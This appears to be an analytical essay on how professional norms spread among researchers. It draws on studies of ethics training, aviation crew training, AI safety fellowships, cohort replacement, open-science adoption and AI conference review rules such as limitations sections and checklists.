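The mid-career results were more favourable to ethics training. Scientists who had received it both in separate courses and within other teaching had lower odds of misusing funds, cutting corners and breaking policies. Instruction may matter more to people who already run projects and can change how they work. All of these findings are correlations, though. Fewer than half of the younger scientists replied, and training may have made some of them better at recognising their own faults and more willing to report them. If so, part of the link between training and poor data handling comes from differences in reporting rather than behaviour.

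*Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands*, a more recent survey of 6,813 academics, reports a similar result for mentoring. Researchers who had good mentoring, or who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms, followed responsible practices more often, while those under pressure to publish followed them less often. Doctoral candidates and junior researchers followed them less often than senior colleagues. This doesn't fit the hope that newcomers will arrive with better habits than the people they join, although students can hardly preregister a study if their supervisor decides against it.

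Where doctors train is associated with how their patients fare. David Asch and colleagues (2009) examined 4.9 million births in Florida and New York, attended by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 hospital training programmes, which last four years and usually follow straight after medical school. Major complications affected 10.3 per cent of women whose doctors trained in the best fifth of programmes and 13.6 per cent of those whose doctors trained in the worst fifth, a rate about a third higher. Doctors' licensing exam scores did not track these rankings, so the difference is unlikely to reflect the knowledge those exams test.

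Some of the difference may come from the kind of doctor each programme attracts, since Asch and colleagues could not assign doctors to hospitals. But if much of it comes from training, then young doctors spend those four years absorbing how their seniors work, and they keep working that way for a long time. The closest equivalents in AI are a doctoral student's research group and an engineer's first team.

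If students learn more from the setting they work in than from the syllabus, the people who run that setting have to hold a norm before students can learn it there. A doctoral student whose supervisor never reports failed tests will learn to leave them out, whatever the ethics lecturer said. Supervisors and team leaders therefore need to change first, and the lag for students begins only after they do. Guest speakers from AI companies, like those Harvard's course invited, help only if their companies follow the norm.

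### Retraining airline captains

Airlines had to change the behavior of pilots who were already captains. In the 1970s, researchers traced many crashes to failures of communication and leadership in the cockpit rather than to poor flying. Some captains ignored warnings, and some junior officers noticed a danger but did not insist on it. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United Airlines started the first comprehensive American course in 1981. The training became known as crew resource management, or CRM. It taught captains to invite challenges and junior officers to make them. This is a norm in the full sense because it works only if both sides expect it.

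*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999) is a history of CRM training by the psychologist Robert Helmreich and two colleagues, who had long worked on it. The early courses borrowed from management seminars and included games that had nothing to do with flying. Some pilots dismissed them as charm school. Later versions dealt with real cockpit tasks and had crews fly complete missions together in a simulator, with feedback afterwards. In 1990, the US aviation regulator offered airlines more freedom over how they trained pilots if every crew received both CRM training and the simulator missions.

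The first course came two years after the workshop, and the regulator's offer came nine years after that. In that time an airline could train its serving captains, whereas most new pilots trained in 1981 would still have been waiting to become captains. But airlines had advantages that AI companies lack. Pilots already returned regularly for training and checks, so airlines could add the new material to those sessions. Pilots also risk dying in any crash they cause, which gives them a strong personal reason to listen.

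Even so, the retraining had clear failures. Helmreich and colleagues reported that a small number of pilots rejected the ideas outright, and that extra training did not win them over. Acceptance also tended to fade with time, even among pilots who took refresher courses. Programmes designed in the United States worked poorly in countries where juniors were less willing to question a superior. An AI company that sent its managers on a single two-day course should expect some to reject the ideas and others to accept them at first but lose that commitment over time.

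Helmreich and colleagues could not prove the benefit of crew training by counting crashes, because accidents were too rare and the training varied too much between airlines. They relied instead on surveys of pilots' attitudes and on observers who watched crews at work, and concluded that courses combined with simulator practice and refreshers changed behaviour in the cockpit. Catastrophic AI failures are also too rare to count, so a company that retrained its staff would need to observe practice directly, for example by checking how often teams ran the tests they had learned.

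### Fellowships and short courses in AI safety

The AI safety field runs its own short training programs outside universities. BlueDot Impact offers short introductory courses online. ARENA is a roughly month-long bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research. MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for about three months. Of the three, MATS most resembles the mentoring associated with better conduct in Anderson's survey.

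Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support AI safety training, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in the field in 2026. That is more than four times the 455 or so students in seven university electives the size of Harvard's. Kairos and Constellation expect only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work, such as policy. The 2,000 estimate is cited by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and promotes work on AI safety. Demand for some places far exceeds supply, and one round of a three-month policy fellowship drew thousands of applications.

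The best-documented results come from BlueDot. According to 80,000 Hours, its courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. That count comes from within the field, and it doesn't show how many of them would have found such jobs anyway. 80,000 Hours assumes the courses made each of them only about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, which would make BlueDot responsible for nearly 100 careers. Roughly one career for every 70 people reached may be good value for an organisation with seven staff, but nobody has measured the 10 per cent figure.

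The count of BlueDot graduates in AI safety jobs is hard to reconcile with another figure from 80,000 Hours, which puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2025 at a little over a thousand. Unless the field has grown a great deal since, both figures can be right only if nearly everyone in it is a BlueDot graduate. More likely, the two figures use different definitions of an AI safety job, or many people took a BlueDot course when they were already on their way into the field.

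A survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, is further evidence that such programmes steer careers. More than 60 per cent of several hundred people in the field named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their path. But the survey covered only people in the field, so it cannot show how many took a course and went elsewhere. It also relies on respondents' memories of why they chose their careers, and 80,000 Hours, which reports the result, runs such projects.

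All these outcomes are jobs. A programme can place every graduate in safety research without changing how a frontier developer tests its models, because the graduates may work elsewhere or have no say over releases. A better measure of whether norms spread would be what alumni do at frontier developers, such as whether their teams publish failed tests or let outsiders examine a model. Programmes could survey their alumni about this fairly cheaply, though the answers would again be self-reported. As a stronger test, programmes with far more good applicants than places could choose among borderline candidates by lottery, then compare those admitted with those turned away a few years later.

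The fellowships do have a clear speed advantage. A three-month programme takes people who already know how to program or do research, and it can change its contents for the next intake. Some participants are mid-career and could return to positions of authority. But 80,000 Hours describes a field with many people early in their careers and few experienced managers, so a large share of the 2,000 fellows will probably still take a long time to reach a position where they decide how to build a system.

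### Whom student groups should recruit when time is short

Some organisers of university AI safety groups have already adapted to forecasts of early transformative AI. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a forum post that drew on a workshop for organisers in Berkeley, starts from the claim that AI will make human safety researchers largely obsolete once it can do nearly all remote jobs, so recruits need to contribute before then. The post advises groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could do meaningful work within two to three years. It also recommends running selective programmes rather than large events, and approaching professors in relevant fields directly.

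According to the post, technically skilled students who could not contribute to safety research within three years should turn to AI policy, because the field is younger and there is less to learn. Organisers who already do valuable research should not give it up to run a group. Other organisers should ask whether they could become good researchers within two to three years and, if so, consider using the group to help them do so.

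A commenter disagreed about graduate students, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work and that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year window. The post's author welcomed this, since undergraduates are easier to involve. Neither gave figures. The commenter could be right about the most gifted students, who need little prior knowledge in a young field, while the author could be right about the average student, since doctoral students have already learned to carry a project through. Fellowship programmes that admit both undergraduates and graduate students could settle part of the question by comparing what each group had produced after two years.

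They disagree about research output, but spreading norms may call for a different choice. An undergraduate with a brilliant result may influence other researchers through the paper, but has no students or staff to train. A professor who starts requiring honest reports of failed tests changes the habits of a whole research group, including people who would never join a safety club. Judging by the evidence from mentoring and medical training, the post's advice to approach professors is therefore more useful for spreading norms than its advice on choosing students.

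The post also recommends that groups plan for succession by keeping written records and having leaders train their replacements. Its reasons are that timelines could be longer than people think, new capable students arrive every year, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a defunct group.

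## How fast newcomers replace the people in post

For a course to change how a profession works, people who took it must make up a good share of the profession, and that takes time even after the first graduates arrive. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. As newcomers enter and older members leave, the typical view shifts even if nobody changes their mind. A profession can also change when people already in post alter their views or habits.

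### The share of newcomers

Suppose a workforce of N people grows at a steady rate g while its members leave at a steady rate q, both compounded continuously. After t years the workforce numbers N × exp(gt), and N × exp(−qt) of the original members are still there. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the veterans' share, exp(−(g + q)t). Everyone else is new, so the newcomers' share is:

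s = 1 − exp(−(g + q)t)

Growth and departures add equally to the share of newcomers, because an employer has to hire someone for each new post and each vacated one. With g = 0.25 and q = 0.10, the workforce roughly doubles in three years and about 65 per cent of it are newcomers. With both rates at 0.03, newcomers make up only about 16 per cent after three years.

Few of these newcomers will bring a particular norm with them. Suppose 30 per cent of entrants took a course that taught it, and 30 per cent of those still follow it at work. Then 9 per cent of entrants follow the norm, and if newcomers hold 65 per cent of posts, those who follow it hold about 6 per cent.

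| Years | Newcomers, fast growth | Carrying the norm | Newcomers, slow growth | Carrying the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.7% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 5.9% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.4% | 26% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 97% | 8.7% | 45% | 4.1% |

The share carrying the norm never passes 9 per cent, however long one waits. Turnover alone would therefore never bring it to the range of 10 to 25 per cent in which Rogers thought new ideas take off, or to Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point for states, which is about a third. For the norm to reach a third of the fast-growing workforce within three years, just over half of all entrants would have to arrive with it and keep it.

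The assumption that 30 per cent of entrants have been taught the norm is generous, because the seven safety electives counted earlier would enrol the equivalent of about 1.5 per cent of the people who graduate each year from large American computing departments. Frontier developers may recruit more heavily from the universities that offer such courses, so the share among their entrants could be higher. The figure for how many keep the norm is a guess.

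The growth and exit rates are also illustrations, not measurements of any company. An employer could calculate its own share of newcomers from its staff lists, without the formula. If a company had 500 employees three years ago, still employs 400 of them and now has 1,500 in all, 1,100 of its employees, or 73 per cent, are new.

But many of those 1,100 may be experienced engineers from rival companies, who finished their education years ago and missed the new course. A company's turnover can therefore greatly exaggerate how many of its staff were students recently. Judging a course requires the entry and exit rates of the whole profession, which exclude moves between AI companies. The formula also assumes that newcomers and veterans are equally likely to leave. If recent recruits leave sooner, their share will be smaller.

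The delay between deciding to offer a course and its students starting work further reduces the share of workers who hold the norm. Students of a new elective start work about a year after a professor decides to offer it, so three years after the decision, only two years' worth of entrants could have taken it. In the fast-growing workforce, that lowers the share from about 6 per cent to 4.5 per cent. A new required first-year course takes at least four years to produce a graduate, so after three years it has added nobody to the workforce.

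### A majority that doesn't decide

Newcomers can outnumber veterans long before they make any design decisions. Suppose that making these decisions takes *a* years of experience. After *t* years, only newcomers who entered in the first *t* − *a* years qualify. The same formula, with *t* − *a* in place of *t*, gives their share of all the people with enough experience.

The lowest figure assumed earlier for how long a graduate who goes straight into industry takes to gain authority was three years. On that assumption, after three years newcomers make up 65 per cent of the fast-growing workforce but none of the people eligible to decide. After five years they make up 83 per cent of the workforce and half of those eligible. In the slow-growing workforce, they make up 26 per cent of the workforce and 11 per cent of those eligible after five years.

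Fast growth may shorten newcomers' wait for senior posts, because a company that doubles in size needs more team leaders than it has experienced staff. But it can also fill those posts with experienced people from outside. Either way, only some of those eligible will decide how to train or release a model, and the company's founders may keep making those decisions for a decade.

Newcomers can still influence the people near them. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of how new ideas spread in biomedical research, found that researchers close to an innovator in the network took up young innovators' ideas the most, while mid-career innovators' ideas did best among researchers further away. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019), a text analysis of 20 million biomedical articles, found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new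 ideas, and that having a more experienced researcher as the last author helped. A new engineer who knows how to test for dangerous capabilities may likewise need a senior colleague who wants the tests done. Both studies concern scientific ideas, though, which don't oblige anyone to do extra work before a deadline, as a safety norm might.

### Planck's principle

So far the calculation has assumed that veterans never change. The best-known statement of this assumption comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

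Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested Planck's principle on the reception of Darwin's theory among British scientists. Those who rejected evolution were about ten years older than those who accepted it, but age was only a minor factor in whether a scientist accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, describes a study of the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 that found no effect of age on accepting evolution, and another in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier says plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years, much too fast to be explained by geologists dying off. He thinks most scientists change their minds when the arguments are good.

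These cases are all scientific revolutions, in which the evidence eventually becomes very hard to ignore. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for Planck's effect in ordinary biomedical research, where a leading scientist's preferences might matter more. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They then compared these scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had survived.

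After a leading scientist died, the number of papers by their collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years the rise had made up for the fall. The increase was largest among the most cited papers, with over a third more in the top 1 per cent. The leading scientists had apparently been keeping others out, though seldom on purpose. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge such a prominent figure.

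This gives Planck some support, but most of the people who moved in were scientists from other fields rather than a new generation. About half of the articles by non-collaborators came from authors with no earlier work in the subfield, but only about 1 per cent came from scientists publishing for the first time. A field can therefore get new ideas from newcomers without waiting for them to finish a degree. In AI, experienced security engineers who moved into model testing could bring their profession's habits with them.

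Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other sciences, particularly those in which expensive equipment concentrates work in a few large teams. Training frontier models is that kind of work. An outsider who disagreed with a leading biologist needed a laboratory and a grant, but someone who disagrees with how a frontier developer tests its models can't easily train a comparable model.

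### How far adults' views shift

Surveys in which the same people are questioned repeatedly can show how often adults change their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults. The survey's interviewers questioned several groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014.

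Kiley and Vaisey used the third interview to test whether people who changed their answer between the first and second had really changed their minds. If they had, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If the change came from a passing mood or a misread question, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. The resulting measure is 0.5 when both predict equally well and approaches 1 when only the second matters. For most questions it fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

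One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. About half of them (129) would have repeated the new answer in the third interview even if their underlying views had never changed. The actual number was 147, so about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. About 40 per cent of the 183 questions showed no lasting change, and no question showed lasting change in more than 5 per cent of the sample.

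These results look discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade senior engineers, but the method doesn't detect a shift if everyone moves the same way at once. A profession whose members all became somewhat keener on outside evaluation would look unchanged. Kiley and Vaisey also left out questions about people's work, and few of their respondents will have been asked to accept a new professional standard.

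The exceptions are more encouraging. Lasting change was more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a political party, than in private attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey explain that someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which makes it easier to keep going. All six questions about gay rights, a very prominent issue at the time, showed lasting change. So did confidence in the executive branch of government, but mainly among people interviewed before and after a new president took office, who were therefore judging a different administration. Age mattered less than Planck's claim implies. Of the 108 questions with any lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and older people changed more on eight of those.

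Other researchers think short surveys miss a lot. *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)* used six long-running surveys to test a model in which early experience has lasting effects but people keep adapting after major life transitions. Joining a company may be one such transition. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* suggests that researchers have disagreed partly because they asked whether adults change at all, when they should have asked how much of the difference between people this change explains.

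### Researchers who changed their habits in mid-career

Over the past fifteen years, many social scientists have adopted open-science practices, such as posting data and code online so that others can check a result. Another is preregistration, which means recording hypotheses or planned analyses before carrying out a study. Like the norm that AI researchers should state the limits of their findings, these practices make it easier for others to find weaknesses in a researcher's work.

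Christensen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported a steep increase in the use of open-science practices among economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists in *Open Science Practices are on the Rise*. Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) added a second round of the same survey in *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, for a total of 3,257 respondents. Among 782 scholars who already had their doctorates by 2009, they found that the share who had used at least one open-science practice rose from 49 per cent by 2010 to 87 per cent by 2020. No newcomers could join this group, so none of the rise came from cohort replacement.

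This means about three quarters of the scholars who had not used any of these practices by 2010 started in the next ten years. At a constant rate, about a third of those remaining would start in any three years. If veterans in the fast-growing AI workforce took up a safety norm at that rate, starting from none, those who adopted it would make up about 12 per cent of the workforce after three years, compared with 6 per cent for newly taught entrants. In the slow-growing workforce, the figures would be 28 per cent and 1.5 per cent. If the norm spreads as easily as open science did, persuading the people already in the field could therefore achieve more than waiting for newcomers, even if the field doubles in three years.

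It may not, and the 87 per cent also overstates how widely open science is practised, because it counts anyone who has used a practice even once. The survey relied on respondents' memories, and it covered only people who had published in leading journals or studied at highly ranked universities. Just over half of those invited took part. Ferguson and colleagues did check a sample of answers against public websites and judged them 80 per cent accurate. They also found that people who had adopted a practice had usually followed it in their latest project.

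Adoption looks much lower when articles are counted instead of people. In *Measuring transparency in the social sciences*, Scoggins and Robertson (2024) used software to search 93,931 articles published from 2010 to 2021 in 160 political science and international relations journals. About 21 per cent of the statistical papers had open data, and 5 per cent of the experiments were preregistered. The two studies are compatible, because a scholar who has posted data once may have published ten other papers without it, and Scoggins and Robertson covered many lesser journals. Similarly, a frontier developer that has invited outside evaluators once would count as an adopter on the survey's measure, even if it released its next five models without them.

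Ferguson and colleagues found little credible evidence that doctoral students supported open science more than published authors did, and fewer students had practised it, perhaps because they had had fewer chances. In *The struggle to make transparency mainstream*, Brohmer and Hoffmann (2025) examined 379 studies in 91 doctoral theses from two German-speaking psychology departments. Open practices increased only modestly between 2018 and 2022, and the department where they were better established did not differ significantly from the other. The study is small, but it suggests that a department's approval of a norm may not be enough for students to absorb it.

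### Why some habits changed and others didn't

Social scientists took up open science as their surroundings changed; they were not unusually open-minded adults. BITSS's *The State of Social Science (3S) Survey*, the project page for the survey, notes that adoption rose alongside new technology and new institutional policies. The timing alone doesn't show that these caused the rise, but it fits the exceptions in the General Social Survey, where lasting change was more common when other people or institutions helped to keep it going. Someone who answers a survey question about abortion at home lacks that support, with no deadline, no website to post the answer on and no colleague who will notice if it changes.

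The effort a practice takes also strongly affects how widely it spreads. *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature* covers about 2.75 million open-access articles. Almost none of those published in 1990 declared conflicts of interest or shared data or code. By 2020 an estimated 90 per cent declared conflicts of interest, which takes a sentence, while 15 per cent shared data and 3 per cent shared code, which can take weeks of tidying up. A large part of a profession can retire in thirty years, so even new generations did not make the more laborious practices normal.

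The three AI safety norms differ in the same way. Stating the limits of a finding takes a researcher an afternoon and is perhaps a little embarrassing, so people in post could adopt the norm quickly. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes far more work and can delay a release. Outside evaluation also lets strangers find faults that the company would rather find itself.

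## Conference review rules: quick compliance, slower change in practice

Conference organisers can require authors to state the limits of their findings by adding a rule to the call for papers. Authors comply because they want to publish, even if they haven't changed their minds, and reviewers check that they have complied. The big AI conferences meet every year, so organisers who announced a rule in late 2026 could apply it to papers submitted in 2027. If a department adopted a required first-year course on the same day, the first students to take it would not graduate before 2030.

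Senior authors have to comply with conference rules at the same time as their students, and they face the same penalty. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), may reject papers without a full review if they break its requirements.

Authors comply with conference review rules very quickly. The best available evidence suggests that most of them don't change how they do their research, though this is harder to measure than compliance.

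### The NeurIPS impact statement

In early 2020, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced that every paper submitted that year must discuss the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad. More than 9,000 papers came in. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that about 9 per cent of them lacked the section. Accepted papers needed the section before publication, so by the end of the year practically every published paper had one.

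*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from 1,898 accepted papers. The statements had a mean length of 169 words. In 185 papers (10 per cent) the authors opted out, for example by writing that a statement did not apply, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable use. Authors opted out in a quarter of theory papers, compared with 2 per cent of applications papers. A rough count of positive and negative words suggested that authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Nanayakkara and her co-authors read 300 of the statements closely and found some that described only benefits.

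Few authors seem to have spent long on their broader impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. Most of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three quarters believed that nobody had considered it when judging their paper, and almost 90 per cent found it unclear how reviewers would assess it. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Others valued the exercise because it made them think about the effects of their research.

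The survey is small, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer it. But if its respondents are typical, the rule failed to persuade authors that their colleagues expected the behaviour. It didn't help that the organisers told authors they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, while warning in the call for papers that they might reject one on ethical grounds.

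Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. Removing a dataset is a change in practice, but at most 11 of more than 9,000 papers faced this kind of pressure.

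The requirement lasted one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss societal impacts, so they replaced the separate statement with a checklist. One of its questions was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative impacts. Organisers can evidently withdraw a rule as fast as they can introduce it, and the next year's organisers may have different views. A norm that exists only in the call for papers is therefore fragile, however many authors comply with it.

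### What NeurIPS enforces now

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and warns in its guidelines that it will desk reject any paper submitted without one. The answers matter less than including the checklist. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors deserve credit for being open about limitations and possible harms. For these papers, NeurIPS also lets authors put a broader impact statement in an appendix, outside the nine-page limit.

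Organisers have good reason not to reject a paper for an honest "no", because authors would then learn to write "yes". But this means that organisers strictly require authors to include the checklist and largely trust them to answer it honestly.

Ethics review continues alongside the checklist, and it depends on volunteers. In May 2026, NeurIPS asked for people to review up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July (NeurIPS, 2026). With that workload and schedule, a volunteer can read a paper's statements about consent or misuse but can't visit the laboratory or rerun the experiments.

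Code gives reviewers something more concrete to check than a paragraph does. NeurIPS had a code-submission policy in 2019, the year before the impact statement, as part of a reproducibility programme. Experience at security conferences suggests that it is hard to get working code from authors. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences over a decade. Only 40 per cent of the papers came with code or similar materials, and only 44 per cent of those materials ran, so about 18 per cent of the papers had code that worked. Some of the conferences appointed committees to test the materials, but this brought no statistically significant improvement in how often authors supplied them or how often they ran.

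Keita and Homan point out that such testing is optional and at most conferences takes place after acceptance, too late to affect whether the paper gets in. They also note that working code doesn't prove that it produced the numbers in the paper. They want an independent service to record each computation as it runs and sign the record, so that authors can't alter it later. They have built a tool that does this, so they have an interest in the rule they propose. The rule also wouldn't catch an experiment that was honest but left out an important test.

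### Limitations sections: from a tenth of papers to nearly all

The clearest evidence of fast compliance comes from two conferences on language processing, ACL and EMNLP. EMNLP made a previously optional section on a paper's limitations compulsory in 2022, and ACL followed in 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the section in papers from 2020 to 2025 and found it in fewer than 10 per cent of those from before the rule.

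| Conference | Accepted papers | Without a limitations section | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2022 | 1,376 | 30 | 97.8% |
| ACL 2023 | 1,976 | 22 | 98.9% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 2,106 | 16 | 99.2% |
| ACL 2024 | 1,915 | 11 | 99.4% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 2,271 | 3 | 99.9% |
| ACL 2025 | 3,086 | 13 | 99.6% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,214 | 0 | 100% |

Only 95 of the 15,944 papers published under the rule lacked a limitations section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. Nearly the whole field, including veterans, changed its papers between one conference and the next. By contrast, about a third of the social scientists who had not yet adopted an open science practice took up their first in any three-year period.

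The content of the limitations sections also changed. Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to sort the statements into types, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of papers. The average number of types of limitation per section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025, while the typical length settled at around 140 to 150 words. The share of authors who admitted that their study was narrow in scope, for instance because they had tested only small models or only a few languages, rose from about 30 per cent to over 65 per cent.

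The rule may not have caused this shift. Large language models came to dominate the field at about the same time, and a university group that can't afford to test the largest ones has a new limitation to report. Thaeprasit and colleagues make this point and do not claim that the rule caused the shift.

Some authors include the required section but admit no limitation in it, as happened in 90 papers from 2025 (1.4 per cent). Some of these authors left extending the work to other cases for future research, without saying that they had not tested those cases. More often, authors state a limitation and then soften it. When they followed a limitation with another kind of remark, 40 per cent of those remarks concerned future work, and only 8 per cent described something the authors had already done about the problem.

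Those two percentages are the closest the study comes to measuring practice, but they can miss the rule's best outcome. An author who notices an untested condition while drafting the section, and then tests it, no longer has that limitation to report, so the improvement would often not show in the text. Detecting it would require comparing drafts or asking authors what they did in the weeks before the deadline. Until someone does that, the study is strong evidence that the rule changed what papers say, but weak evidence on whether it changed the experiments behind them.

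### Ticking boxes at EMNLP 2025

A longer form doesn't necessarily get more careful answers. Authors at EMNLP also fill in a checklist of 23 questions about responsible research, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each. The organisers published the completed checklists for the 2025 conference, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed all 3,214.

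Jinnath and Zhao's most striking claim is that about two thirds are not properly addressed, but it's hard to tell what this is two thirds of. In the introduction, they write that two out of three best practices for responsible research are not addressed consistently, while a figure caption seems to refer to the checklists or their items. They show no calculation for either version, and neither follows from their published totals. For the main group of 1,809 papers, 57.8 per cent of answers were "yes", 11.3 per cent "no" and 30.9 per cent "not applicable". Even if every answer other than "yes" counted as a failure, the failure rate would be 42 per cent. Many of those answers are surely correct, since a team that used no human annotators has no payments to them to report.

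"Two out of three" may instead refer to areas of responsible practice, which Jinnath and Zhao divide into transparency, ethics and societal impact. They found that authors did better on questions about reproducing the work than on questions about ethics or impact. On that reading, the claim describes where the weak answers cluster, and it would be wrong to quote it as a failure rate.

By Jinnath and Zhao's count, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the question of whether they had discussed any potential risks of their work, although every author had to answer it. For many "no" answers, authors also have to explain why they left the practice out. Jinnath and Zhao rated about 45 per cent of 2,074 such explanations as poor because they were ten words or fewer, though they acknowledge that a short explanation can be good. The 213 blank explanations, about a tenth of the total, are a safer measure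 of authors who made no effort.

Some authors also contradicted themselves, for instance by saying they had used or created no data, code or models and then saying they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao give the share of checklists with such contradictions as 6 per cent in their abstract but 15.5 per cent (281 of 1,809) in their detailed results. These checklist errors suggest haste more than dishonesty, and an online form that greyed out irrelevant questions would prevent them.

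Authors have some reason to lean towards "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Better papers can probably answer "yes" honestly more often, so reviewers may not be rewarding the answers themselves. Still, an author who sees this correlation might answer "yes" to be safe. Some authors in the analysis gave the same answer to every question.

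Checklists can also leave out known problems. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from four decades of debate about how to evaluate language systems. It identified 22 recurring concerns, such as test questions leaking into a model's training data, and found that institutional checklists left out many of them. A norm of testing models for dangerous capabilities depends on sound tests, so a checklist that overlooked known flaws in testing would let weak evidence pass as careful work.

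### What authors change after an ethics flag

Most studies of review rules examine accepted papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) instead followed rejected papers, to see whether authors acted on a reviewer's ethical objection once the reviewer had no more power over them. They used ICLR, another large AI conference, because it publishes its reviews and rejected submissions.

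Between 2022 and 2026, ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 papers for ethics review, with the yearly number rising from 107 to 1,100. Of these papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues searched for later versions of them, read the likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. They then compared the two versions of each paper on the point the reviewer had raised.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
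|---|---|---|
| No visible change on the point raised | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 76 of the 446 papers (17 per cent), the authors changed how they did the research. Some removed names from their data or restricted access to it, some obtained consent or ethics board approval, and some added safety evaluations. In a further third of the papers, the authors changed only the text, for example by adding a paragraph on possible harms.

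The 17 per cent could be too low. Nishi and colleagues note that their sample would miss authors who dropped a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest response. They found later versions of only about a quarter of the 1,857 papers. Nobody knows how many of the rest the authors abandoned, and they probably dropped most of those for ordinary reasons such as weak results. The study also leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to get in.

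The figure could also be too high, because a change that answers an objection may have had another cause. A team that adds a safety evaluation in its second version might already have planned it. An unchanged paper isn't always a failure either, since reviewers can be wrong. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues selected for closer reading, the authors had already been following the relevant practice.

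The full review histories of those 25 cases help explain the pattern. During the discussion period, when reviewers can still raise their scores, authors often replied at length and conceded part of the criticism. Some of those concessions were missing from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical point, and a new set of reviewers might not raise it again. The researchers invited 25 authors to interviews, and three agreed. One described reviews as mostly a way to filter papers, and another called peer review an "editorial process". Three authors are too few to represent the profession, but their descriptions fit what the other authors did.

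Much like Rogers's villager, who boiled water to please the health worker, these authors complied while someone whose approval they needed was watching. Unlike her, they did so without adopting the practice the rule was meant to encourage.

### Review at the end of a project

By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually chosen the problem, gathered the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Rewording a sentence then takes a few minutes, while changing the data can take months. Nishi and colleagues think this is a large part of why authors revise their wording but not their methods.

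Other forms of oversight come earlier. Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS statement with ethics boards, which approve research on human subjects before it starts, and with funders that ask about a project's impact before they pay for it. Either can stop or reshape a study while that is still easy to do. But ethics boards look mainly at harm to participants, and funders mostly ask about benefits. Neither would normally ask whether a new training method could help someone build a dangerous model.

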